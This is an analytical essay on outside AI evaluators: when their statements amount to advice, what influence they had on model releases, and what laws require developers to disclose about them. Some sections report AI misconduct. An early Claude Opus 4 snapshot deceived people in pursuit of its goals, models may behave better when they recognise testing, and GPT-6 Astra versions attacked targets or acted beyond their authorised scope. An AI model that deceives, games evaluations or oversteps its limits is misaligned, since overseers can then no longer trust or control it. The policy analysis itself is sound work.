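- Timing, which is objective. A remark on the eve of a launch is more likely to be about the launch than the same remark six months earlier.

Information does not count as advice just because it bears on a decision. If it did, every well-planned evaluation would be advice, because good planning includes working out how the results bear on a decision. France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security has published a paper on what evaluators should prioritise when their resources are limited. According to UK AISI, the British institute, the paper recommends that they begin with this step. That is sensible, because a test that bears on no decision is mostly a waste of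 time and computing power.

Framing alone can't be enough to make information advice either, because a number without any framing is close to meaningless. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state the intent of an evaluation, such as which risks it tests for, so that readers know how to interpret and apply the results. This kind of framing helps the developer reach its own conclusion, whereas the FCA is worried about framing that leaves only one conclusion open.

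*Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that in 2023 nobody formally expected developers to rely on METR's tests. Transluce may now learn how far OpenAI relies on such work. OpenAI's announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, provides for a second assessment in early 2027, in which Transluce would receive information on how evaluation results inform release decisions. An evaluator that knows a certain result will stop a launch can expect the launch to stop when it reports that result. Expecting this still falls short of recommending it, so expected reliance is best treated as supporting evidence that the information was advice.

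The call to act must count most, and fit to the decision is also required. The other four factors help show whether an ambiguous message contains a call to act. The test is whether a reasonable person at the developer, knowing the circumstances, would understand the message as a view on what to do about this release.

### One test result, six statements

Suppose an evaluator gives a new model 100 hacking tasks that its safeguards ought to block, and the model completes 62 of them. The developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards before release if a model completes 50 or more. The developer has asked for the test result but not for an opinion. The launch is four days away, and the evaluator is about to write to the developer's head of safety.

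Neither regulators nor evaluators have classified statements like the ones below. The answers in the table apply the criteria above by analogy, and others could reasonably disagree with some of them.

| What the evaluator writes | Call to act? | Fit to this release? | Selection or framing? | Should the evaluator expect reliance? | Advice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The model scored 62%." | No | Only in subject | Very little | Yes, as a measurement | No |
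| "The model scored 62%. Your last model scored 35%." | No | Partly | Yes, through the comparison | Yes, as a measurement | No, if the comparison is fair |
| "At 62%, the model is over the 50% limit in your framework." | Not in words | Yes | Yes, through the limit | Yes, because the framework makes it decisive | No, if the developer set the limit |
| "We think the safeguards are too weak for a public release." | In effect | Yes | Yes, through an opinion | Yes, as a judgment | Yes |
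| "You could release it to vetted customers first." | A mild one | Yes | Yes, by naming one option | Probably | Yes |
| "Do not release until this is fixed." | Yes | Yes | Yes, through an opinion | Yes, as a judgment | Yes |

The table omits two criteria because they are the same in every row. All six statements arrive four days before launch, which strengthens the case for treating the doubtful ones as advice. The developer has not asked for a view, which weakens it a little. If the head of safety had asked, "Is there any reason we shouldn't launch on Friday?" and the evaluator had replied, "The model scored 62%," most people would take the answer as a yes, so the first row would also be advice.

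The statement about the previous model contains two facts and no opinion, but the FCA would consider why the evaluator chose that comparison. If the evaluator knew that a competitor's model released some months earlier had scored 64%, leaving that out would make 62% look more alarming than it should. The developer could also complain if the evaluator mentioned only the competitor's model, which would make the result look normal. An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by deciding which comparisons to report before it sees the score.

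The legal tests differ most clearly on the statement that the model is over the limit. It is closer to a recommendation under the American financial tests, because the evaluator has fitted the information to one developer's situation and sent it when the natural response is to postpone the launch. It looks like information under the British test, because the evaluator has stated two numbers and compared them. It also closely resembles the share-price alert, in which the client chose the price. The British answer is better, because the developer decided in advance what a score of 50 would mean and the evaluator has only told the developer that the condition is met.

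An evaluator who says the safeguards are too weak for a public release is giving an opinion of the developer's plan. "The safeguards are too weak to stop a skilled attacker" would be a technical judgment, much like the engineer's view that a water plant is too small. A careful evaluator could make that judgment, give its evidence, and leave the developer to decide whether the safeguards are too weak for a public release. The developer would probably reach the same conclusion from either statement, but with only the technical judgment, it would reach that conclusion itself.

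The suggestion about vetted customers names a single option four days before the launch, which makes it a suggestion to take that option under both the American tests and the British one. It is polite and leaves the choice open, so a developer might plausibly say that it received only an idea. A balanced list of options, with the case for and against each, would be closer to information.

"Do not release until this is fixed" is advice in the ordinary sense. The Federal Advisory Committee Act would not apply if one researcher said it to a federal official in a personal capacity, because the official would have received only one person's advice. The Act probably would apply if five evaluators met at an agency's request and agreed on the same sentence. Both messages are clearly advice, so the disagreement is about what should follow from it.

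Intent makes little difference to these answers. An evaluator who writes "The model is over your limit" may hope to stop the launch or may not care whether it goes ahead. A rule based on intent would be nearly impossible to apply, and it would reward evaluators who kept their motives to themselves.

### When a score decides the matter

Some people would object that the first three statements are also advice. If a framework requires added safeguards once a score reaches 50%, reporting "62%" has the same consequence as saying "do not release yet", and the evaluator knows this when it sends the number. Calling only the second one advice may then seem evasive.

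A score that triggers a threshold can influence a release decision more than any number of recommendations, so a developer that disclosed only the advice it received would leave out some of the most important outside input. But a score and a recommendation differ in who makes the judgment. If an evaluator reports only a score of 62%, and that exceeds the limit in the developer's framework, the developer judged 62% to be too high when it set the limit. The developer has to answer for that judgment, since it might have set the limit too high or too low, and it can still break its own rule. An evaluator that says "do not release" has made its own judgment, and people can ask it for its reasons.

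This reply works less well when the evaluator helped to set the threshold. METR prototyped an approach in which developers scale their safeguards to a model's measured capabilities, and it says many developers have since adopted policies based on it. General help with a framework is advice about policy, and treating every later score as new advice would stretch the word too far. If an evaluator proposes the limit for a specific model and then reports that the model exceeds it, however, it is in the same position as the firm that both chose the share price and sent the alert, and its report is advice on the release.

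The reply also assumes that the score leaves little room for judgment. That is roughly true with 62 tasks completed out of 100, but it would not be with 51. When the true rate is near 50%, a test of 100 independent tasks has a standard error of about five percentage points from chance alone, so a model that completes 51 tasks on Monday might complete 46 on Tuesday. The evaluator may also have to decide whether two half-finished attacks count as completed. Near a limit, small choices like this can determine whether the model is released, so the evaluator ought to report how they affected the score. An evaluator who then says "the model is over your limit" is giving an opinion about uncertain evidence, while one who reports "51%, with a margin that includes your limit" is still giving information.

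Most real thresholds, including OpenAI's, are vaguer than a number, so an evaluator that tells OpenAI "this model is Critical" has interpreted the framework as well as the score. That is still better described as a finding rather than advice, because the evaluator classified the model and OpenAI decided what would follow from the classification. But a disclosure should say that the evaluator chose the category, since readers might otherwise assume OpenAI did.

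### Would evaluators stop speaking frankly?

A second objection is that evaluators will say less if too much of what they say counts as advice. Much of their usefulness may come from informal conversation. For example, an engineer might ask whether a result looks odd, and a researcher at the evaluator might say she would rerun the test before trusting it. If either expects the exchange to appear in a system card, they may not have it.

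British financial regulation offers some evidence for this worry. In 2023 the FCA and the Treasury began reviewing the boundary between advice and less formal guidance, partly because firms were holding back help from customers for fear of crossing it. Since April 2026 there has been a middle category called targeted support, which lets firms with the right permission make suggestions to groups of customers in similar circumstances without assessing each customer as fully as an adviser would.

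The comparison has limits, since a British firm that gives advice when it meant to give only information may face compensation claims or prosecution. Under a rule that required only disclosure, an evaluator that gave advice would at most have its recommendation published. It might still fear that an annoyed developer would not invite it back. The developer could also decide never to ask for opinions, to avoid having to report that it had ignored one. METR published its gpt-oss recommendations together with OpenAI's follow-up in October 2025, and OpenAI still chose it for an embedded assessment a year later. That is mildly reassuring, although a company can accept recommendations about how to run an experiment much more easily than a recommendation to cancel a launch.

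Under a very narrow definition, where only an explicit "do not release" counts as advice, evaluators and developers could both get around the rule with hints. Someone who knows the evaluator can learn a great deal from "We were quite surprised by this result." FINRA's principle that several messages may together amount to a recommendation is meant to cover such hints. But if a team spends four months inside a company, the same principle could treat its many casual remarks as advice, even if nobody remembers giving any.

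The distinction between group and individual advice in the Federal Advisory Committee Act suggests a reasonable compromise. A developer could disclose the recommendations that an evaluator makes as an organisation about a release decision, and leave out what individual researchers say to engineers during the work. There would have to be an exception for advice given to people with a formal part in the decision. If a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group asks one of Apollo's researchers whether she would release the model, and she says no, OpenAI should have to disclose her answer even if she was speaking only for herself.

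## What influence have outside evaluators had on actual releases?

Outside evaluators have clearly changed how developers test their models and what they write about the risks, but it is much harder to find a release that went differently because of them. In the best documented cases, which come from OpenAI and Anthropic, the evaluators mostly changed an experiment or a report. One evaluator advised a developer not to deploy a model, but it isn't clear how much the advice affected the decision.

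### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic asked Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for scheming and sabotage, and described the outcome in the model's system card that May. Apollo found that the snapshot took its instructions at face value, including instructions to pursue a goal at all costs, and would deceive people when this served the goal. It did so more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot internally or externally.

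Anthropic trained the model further and released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. The company reported that later snapshots deceived people much less often in similar scenarios, but still did sometimes. Anthropic ran those later tests itself, so readers know that Apollo objected to an early version but must rely on Anthropic's claim that the objection no longer applied.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing Apollo's advice when it could have kept it private, but it is unclear how much the advice influenced the release. Anthropic wrote that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had seen in similarly early snapshots. It had also discovered that it had accidentally left out a dataset meant to make the model resist harmful instructions. Since Anthropic knew about the fault and how to fix it, it would probably have done so anyway, and developers rarely mean to release an early snapshot.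 Apollo may still have made the problem harder to ignore, or helped staff who wanted more time to work on it make their case.

### The gpt-oss review

OpenAI could not withdraw the weights of its gpt-oss models once people had downloaded them, so before publishing them its staff tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous in biology and hacking as they could. They imagined an attacker with good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

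OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the outside reviewers as METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist. They received an early draft of the research paper and details of the training data, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers. They also saw transcripts from tests of o4-mini, the OpenAI model on which the company first tried the method. The main experiments on gpt-oss-120b came afterwards, so the reviewers could still affect them.

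METR later explained that OpenAI set narrow limits on what outside evaluators could recommend. A recommendation had to help draw out the model's dangerous capabilities or add to the tests. It also had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry it out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also included mitigations. METR did not assess the merits of releasing the weights, and the review gave it no place to object to the release. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the one OpenAI had imagined, or a biology startup that might retrain the model heavily for its own purposes and then publish the result.

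METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. Its own count of what OpenAI implemented comes to eight.

| Subject | Recommended | Of which high-urgency | Implemented | Of which high-urgency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawing out capabilities | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

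Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model must identify what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had come close to a High rating in biology. It had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so a model that scored better on ProtocolQA might have reached High. METR asked OpenAI to check that the test was sound and to train gpt-oss on material more like it. OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version of the test and added training examples in which o3 had inserted errors into biology procedures. The retrained model still scored below the median expert's 42%.

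I would not call these cosmetic changes.

The extra training could have made the model outperform the experts, which would have greatly weakened OpenAI's case for publishing the weights.

METR reports that OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of its 17 recommendations, one more than METR's table shows. The difference is probably METR's request for clear criteria for rating a model High, which OpenAI lists as implemented but METR counts as only partly addressed.

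The model card has no separate figure for METR, only totals for all three reviewers: 22 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as high-urgency. These totals are hard to reconcile with METR's. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other two reviewers made only five, yet six of the 12 high-urgency ones would have to be theirs. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations that the reviewers had ranked differently, but the card has no explanation for the discrepancy.

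The disagreement over the High criteria matters more than the arithmetic. OpenAI first told METR that it decides holistically, considering test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. OpenAI does publish some indicative thresholds for single tests, but not which combination of scores would make a model High. METR could therefore judge whether OpenAI had measured the model well, but not how close the model had come to being classified as High.

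OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which also received METR's recommendations, reviewed the testing and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level in biology or hacking. OpenAI released the weights on 5 August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the experiments, states that the findings "contributed to our decision" to release, but that the paper does not make the final determination of risk. Outside input can thus be traced from METR's recommendations through the experiments to the release, although nobody has said how much weight it carried in the final decision.

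SecureBio also tested the model itself, and its results were less favorable to OpenAI on the question of whether gpt-oss would noticeably advance what openly available models can do in biology. The retrained version generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the most capable open model at the time. OpenAI then ran its own comparisons with two newer open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and concluded that gpt-oss was not a significant advance. That may well be right, but SecureBio had finished its analysis before the newer models came out, so this part of the case for release rests on OpenAI's own tests.

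### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In a risk report, a developer argues that the risk from its models is acceptably low. Anthropic has repeatedly asked METR to assess whether the evidence and reasoning in Anthropic's risk reports support their conclusions. METR's reviews are long and frank, but they mostly cover models that Anthropic had already released.

The first was partly practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's safety framework, according to Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's deployed models taking harmful actions of their own that contribute to a catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 17 minor and six significant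 issues, and the published version lists nine and three. Anthropic revised its report to deal with many of METR's objections, but METR also added new issues, so the difference between the counts doesn't show how many Anthropic fixed.

The second review concerned Claude Opus 4.6, which was already public when METR started work on 11 February 2026. METR sent Anthropic a draft two weeks later, and Anthropic returned a revised risk report on 3 March. The revisions led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had not specified in testable terms which capabilities a model would need for sabotage.

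METR again agreed with the conclusion but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. Its main worry was that the model might recognise when it was being tested and behave better. Although one would expect a review to support a release, this review relied partly on evidence from the release. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

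METR recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly 100% of its own use of Claude Code, its coding agent, up from about 10%. The updated review still lists this as a recommendation and includes no reply from Anthropic.

The third review was the most critical. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. It reported that none of them believed the model met the company's threshold, which was roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had at first answered differently, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR had missed this in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers.

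METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also criticises the survey's design. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who saw a 40% chance would have given the same answer as someone who saw none. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the survey, and removed that issue from its updated review.

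This review came out on 8 May, about three months after the release of Opus 4.6, and METR noted that it did not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. The review could still affect later releases if Anthropic gathers better evidence for them. In October and November, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report covers events only up to 15 July, so these reviews also came months after the events they covered.

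METR's study of how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research may have more effect on a future decision. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety framework, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a company report on where Anthropic stands against the framework, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If Anthropic agrees with Cotra, METR could reasonably claim to have influenced what follows, though Anthropic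 could reply that it was already reaching the same view independently.

### Other releases in 2026

For several of the year's most important releases, the public knows that outsiders tested the model but not what difference it made.

METR published a summary of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June and called it a predeployment evaluation. Testing before release doesn't show that OpenAI would have delayed or restricted the model if the results had been worse. METR also warned that its estimates of the length of tasks the model could complete were not robust, so they would have been a poor basis for deciding either to release the model or to hold it back.

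Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April because the model could find and exploit software flaws. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking ability and published its results later that month. The results supported Anthropic's caution, but Anthropic had already announced the restriction. The institute may have shared its findings privately before the announcement, but the publication dates don't show whether it did.

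The same difficulty arises with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI began a limited release on 3 September, two days after it rated the model Critical, and blocked the most advanced hacking abilities for ordinary users. On 28 September, The Next Web reported the British institute's findings from its pre-release tests of a version with some safeguards switched off. In simulations, the model attacked targets outside its assignment much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol had. OpenAI may have used these findings to design the restrictions, received them too late, or already learned as much from its own tests.

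Outside evaluators had the least visible role in the year's most drastic release decision. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The news came out on the same day as the British institute's findings about GPT-6 Astra, and both concerned models that went beyond what they had been told to do. Neither the timing nor the similarity is evidence that the institute's work led OpenAI to shelve the later model, and the reported account credits OpenAI's own staff with finding the problem.

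### Why influence is hard to prove

Nobody can observe what a developer would have done without an evaluator, and developers change their models and tests constantly for their own reasons.

In one example, from the gpt-oss review, METR lists the training data on faulty biology procedures as a response to its recommendation, and OpenAI agrees in the model card. But Wallace and colleagues write that they built this dataset because their early experiments had shown that the model was weakest, relative to experts, at finding such faults. Both accounts may be true, since the researchers could have noticed the weakness, started planning the dataset and then built it sooner because METR had asked. Comparing successive drafts of the paper might help to settle such questions, but OpenAI treats its drafts as confidential and had METR remove such a comparison from its published account.

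Both sides also gain from overstating the influence. A developer looks more careful if outsiders shaped its decision, and an evaluator can show donors and other developers that its work matters. They have weaker incentives to understate it. A developer may not want to admit that outsiders found something its staff had missed, and an evaluator may not want to share the blame if a release goes badly. METR's count for gpt-oss was lower than OpenAI's, which is some evidence that METR was not inflating its importance.

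Some influence goes unrecorded. Anthropic's staff presumably write a risk report more carefully when they know METR will read it, and any errors they correct beforehand never appear in METR's list of issues.

A review can also be valuable without changing the decision. Suppose a developer will publish a model's weights only if it thinks there is less than a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. Its first estimate is 8%. Outsiders then suggest harder tests for dangerous capabilities, the model does poorly on them, and the estimate falls to 3%. The developer would have released the model either way, so the outsiders didn't influence the decision. But the harder tests could have raised the estimate to 15% and stopped the release. The gpt-oss review may have been a case like this, so the fact that the release went ahead doesn't mean the review was useless.

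### What a list of recommendations can and cannot show

A published list of adopted and rejected recommendations is much better than a statement that a developer "incorporated external feedback". It shows what the outside evaluators asked for, and readers can check some of the changes themselves. It also makes the developer explain some of its refusals, though the developer chooses which ones. In its model card, OpenAI explains why it rejected three high-urgency recommendations but does not list eight others that it says it did not act on.

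The adoption rate means very little. It counts a request for an extra graph the same as a request to publish the criteria for the whole decision. It also depends on what the developer allowed people to recommend. OpenAI's reviewers had to suggest things that OpenAI could do within 14 business days, which should raise the rate. A recommendation to postpone the release could not have appeared on the list.

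An evaluator may count a recommendation as implemented even when it finds only part of what it asked for. METR asked OpenAI for graphs showing whether the model did better in biology and hacking when given more computing time to answer. OpenAI says it added graphs for both subjects. METR found them for only one test but still counted the recommendation as implemented.

A rejected recommendation can matter more than the adopted ones. One reviewer urged OpenAI to leave ProtocolQA out of its thresholds because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying that the test gave a unique safety signal and that dropping it would leave a major gap. ProtocolQA was one of the tests on which gpt-oss fell short of the experts, and that result was one of the reasons for not rating the model High. Without the test, OpenAI might have found the High rating harder to avoid, or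 it might have reached the same conclusion because the model also fell short on a newer test of the same skill. Readers can't tell which without the unpublished criteria.

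## What must developers disclose about outside evaluators by law?

OpenAI chose to publish its reviewers' recommendations on gpt-oss, but no American law passed since then would require a developer to do so. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to report the extent of outside evaluators' involvement with a model, but not what they recommended. The European rules also cover how the evaluators affected the release decision, but developers report this to a regulator, not the public.

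Only the Californian and European disclosure rules are in force in December 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will not require audits until 2028.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or have started to. Its rules on outside evaluators apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

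Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A system card can serve as the report. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The law doesn't define "extent", so it is unclear whether a company has to name the evaluator or say how long the evaluator had access to the model. The results may include an outside evaluator's findings, but only if the company counts the evaluator's test among the assessments it makes under its safety framework.

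Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the requirement as covering the involvement of evaluators "(if any)". That is a fair reading, since SB 53 does not require companies to use them, and a developer that let no outsider test its model could comply by saying so.

SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and check safeguards. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a firm promise to get an outside test would be enforceable. The leading developers have made only looser promises, and it would be hard to prove that a company had broken one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework provides for independent evaluation "when available and feasible", and that Anthropic's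 and Google DeepMind's use the phrase "as appropriate".

The transparency report is also required only when a company deploys a model, which SB 53 defines as making it available to a third party. A company can therefore use a model internally without publishing anything. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risk from internal use, normally every three months, but these are confidential. A cancelled model needs no report either, so if OpenAI never releases GPT-6.1 Astra, California will not require it to publish anything about outsiders' work on that model.

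The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company classed as large.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits. Late amendments also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature. As a result, SB 53 protects an employee who assesses catastrophic risks and reports a serious danger to the attorney general, but not an outside evaluator who reports the same danger.

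*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This worry seems reasonable for outside evaluators, because an official who reads "external experts tested the model" has no obvious reason to ask what the experts said.

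### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models on the European market. It imposes extra duties for models that pose systemic risk, and presumes a model does if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

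Appendix 3.5 of that chapter commits signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. This goes beyond SB 53, which lets companies decide whether to use outside evaluators. A company is exempt if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it started looking early and could not find anyone qualified. Evaluators must have expertise in the risk and experience of testing models, keep information secure, and agree to protect the company's commercial secrets.

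The signatory reports on this in a Model Report, which it normally sends to the European Commission's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. The Model Report must include any available reports from the external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why the signatory chose those evaluators. If there were no external evaluators, the signatory must explain which exception applied.

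The Model Report must also explain why the company decided to go ahead and how it made that decision, including whether and how external evaluators' input informed it. A developer that launched despite advice to delay would have to give the AI Office some account of how it handled that advice. None of the American laws has an equivalent requirement.

The public gets much less information, since signatories publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary must describe the risk assessment's results and the safeguards in broad terms, but it can leave out how the company reached its decision. Companies may also remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

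The AI Act's duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Breaking the Code does not itself lead to a fine, but a signatory that ignores it loses its most convenient evidence of compliance with the Act. A company that has not signed must show by other means that it complies. The Act requires such a company to document any external adversarial testing and give the documents to the AI Office on request, but does not explicitly require it to record how the testing affected the release.

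### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amendment that replaced most of it, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new text, published in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows SB 53 and will require large developers to publish much the same transparency report, including the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement.

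New York's original bill also would have required large developers to retain third-party auditors, but the final act does not, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York's Department of Financial Services can adopt regulations under the act, and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", as MultiState notes. This power may matter more than the act's penalties, because the department could perhaps use it to make developers disclose evaluators' recommendations without another law.

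### Illinois and its annual audits

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, officially the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's law, and the same phrase about the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. Developers must also provide their summaries in a machine-readable format.

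From 1 January 2028, section 10(a)(5) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. As in California, developers need only describe their approach.

Section 10(d) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with section 10. The requirement applies to a company from the same date, or from 90 days after it first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

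The auditor must be competent, which includes having access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Under these rules, Anthropic could not hire Goodfire as its auditor while it holds the stake it took in Goodfire's funding round. The act does not expressly stop a firm from auditing safeguards it helped design, though the auditing standards the firm must follow might.

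The company must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the act. It can insist that the auditor read them on its premises or take no notes. The auditor then writes a report that covers, among other things:

- whether the company substantially complied with section 10, with an explanation of any material deviations;
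- recommendations, where there are any, for how the company can improve its compliance;
- the company's internal controls, and the senior staff responsible for them;
- the methods of the audit and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
- the names of those who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest they have.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact material, including recommendations, only as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must also describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

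Illinois will therefore be the first of these states to make an outsider's recommendations public, but these are the auditor's recommendations about complying with the law. The list doesn't include an evaluator's advice to hold back a particular model, unless the auditor finds that the company broke section 10 in how it handled that advice.

The bill that the Illinois General Assembly passed sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. They apply to a company that fails to have the audit done or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can enforce them. Illinois and New York both expressly rule out private lawsuits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

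### California's new rules for evaluators

California passed two further bills in September 2026 that regulate evaluators rather than developers. SB 813 creates a state designation for independent verification organisations, which assess whether AI systems meet set criteria for safety and risk. To earn it, an organisation must show the state's Government Operations Agency that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations wanting to do this work must have the designation by 2028. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

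Neither bill does much to help someone understand a release. SB 813 does not require any developer to use a designated organisation. If a developer uses one, the reader will know that the state has checked the organisation's qualifications, but not what the organisation told the developer. Kalkar and colleagues observe that frontier companies largely control what outsiders assess, who does the work and what becomes public. Designating evaluators leaves most of that control in place. The same is true of Connecticut's pilot scheme, passed in May 2026, which allows the state to choose up to five verification organisations to assess AI systems against the state's standards.

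### A pledge and a bill

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is not legally binding. The Associated Press reported that it includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and also covers internal controls and a board committee. A signatory that never appointed an auditor would break its pledge but face no fine under the accord. A company could also keep the pledge without making its auditor's conclusions public.

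The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would be much stronger. Every six months, verification organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess large developers to confirm that they were reducing catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues still listed the bill as a proposal in November. If the current Congress does not pass it before ending on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

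If Congress passed such a law, Illinois might accept compliance with it in place of its own act, but only if the federal law required audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's and similar reporting of safety incidents.

### What each rule reaches

The table shows what a developer must disclose about outside evaluators under each set of rules. It leaves out the accord and the federal bill because neither creates a legal duty.

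| Rule | Participation | Findings | Recommendations | Effect on the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53, in force | Yes, to the public | In summary, if the test was part of an assessment under the framework | No | No |
| EU Code, Model Report, in force for signatories | Yes, to the AI Office | Yes, through any available reports | Only if they appear in those reports or in the account of the decision | Yes, to the AI Office |
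| EU Code, public summary | Not necessarily | High-level results only | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, to the public | As in California | No | No |
| Illinois transparency report, from January 2027 | Yes, to the public | As in California | No | No |
| Illinois annual audit, from 2028 | Yes, for the auditor | Yes, on compliance with section 10 | Yes, the auditor's own, on compliance | No |
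| California SB 813 and AB 1405, passed in 2026 | No duty on developers | No duty on developers | No duty on developers | No duty on developers |

The last column has only one "yes", and the public does not see what the developer writes there.

### Opposite advice, identical disclosures

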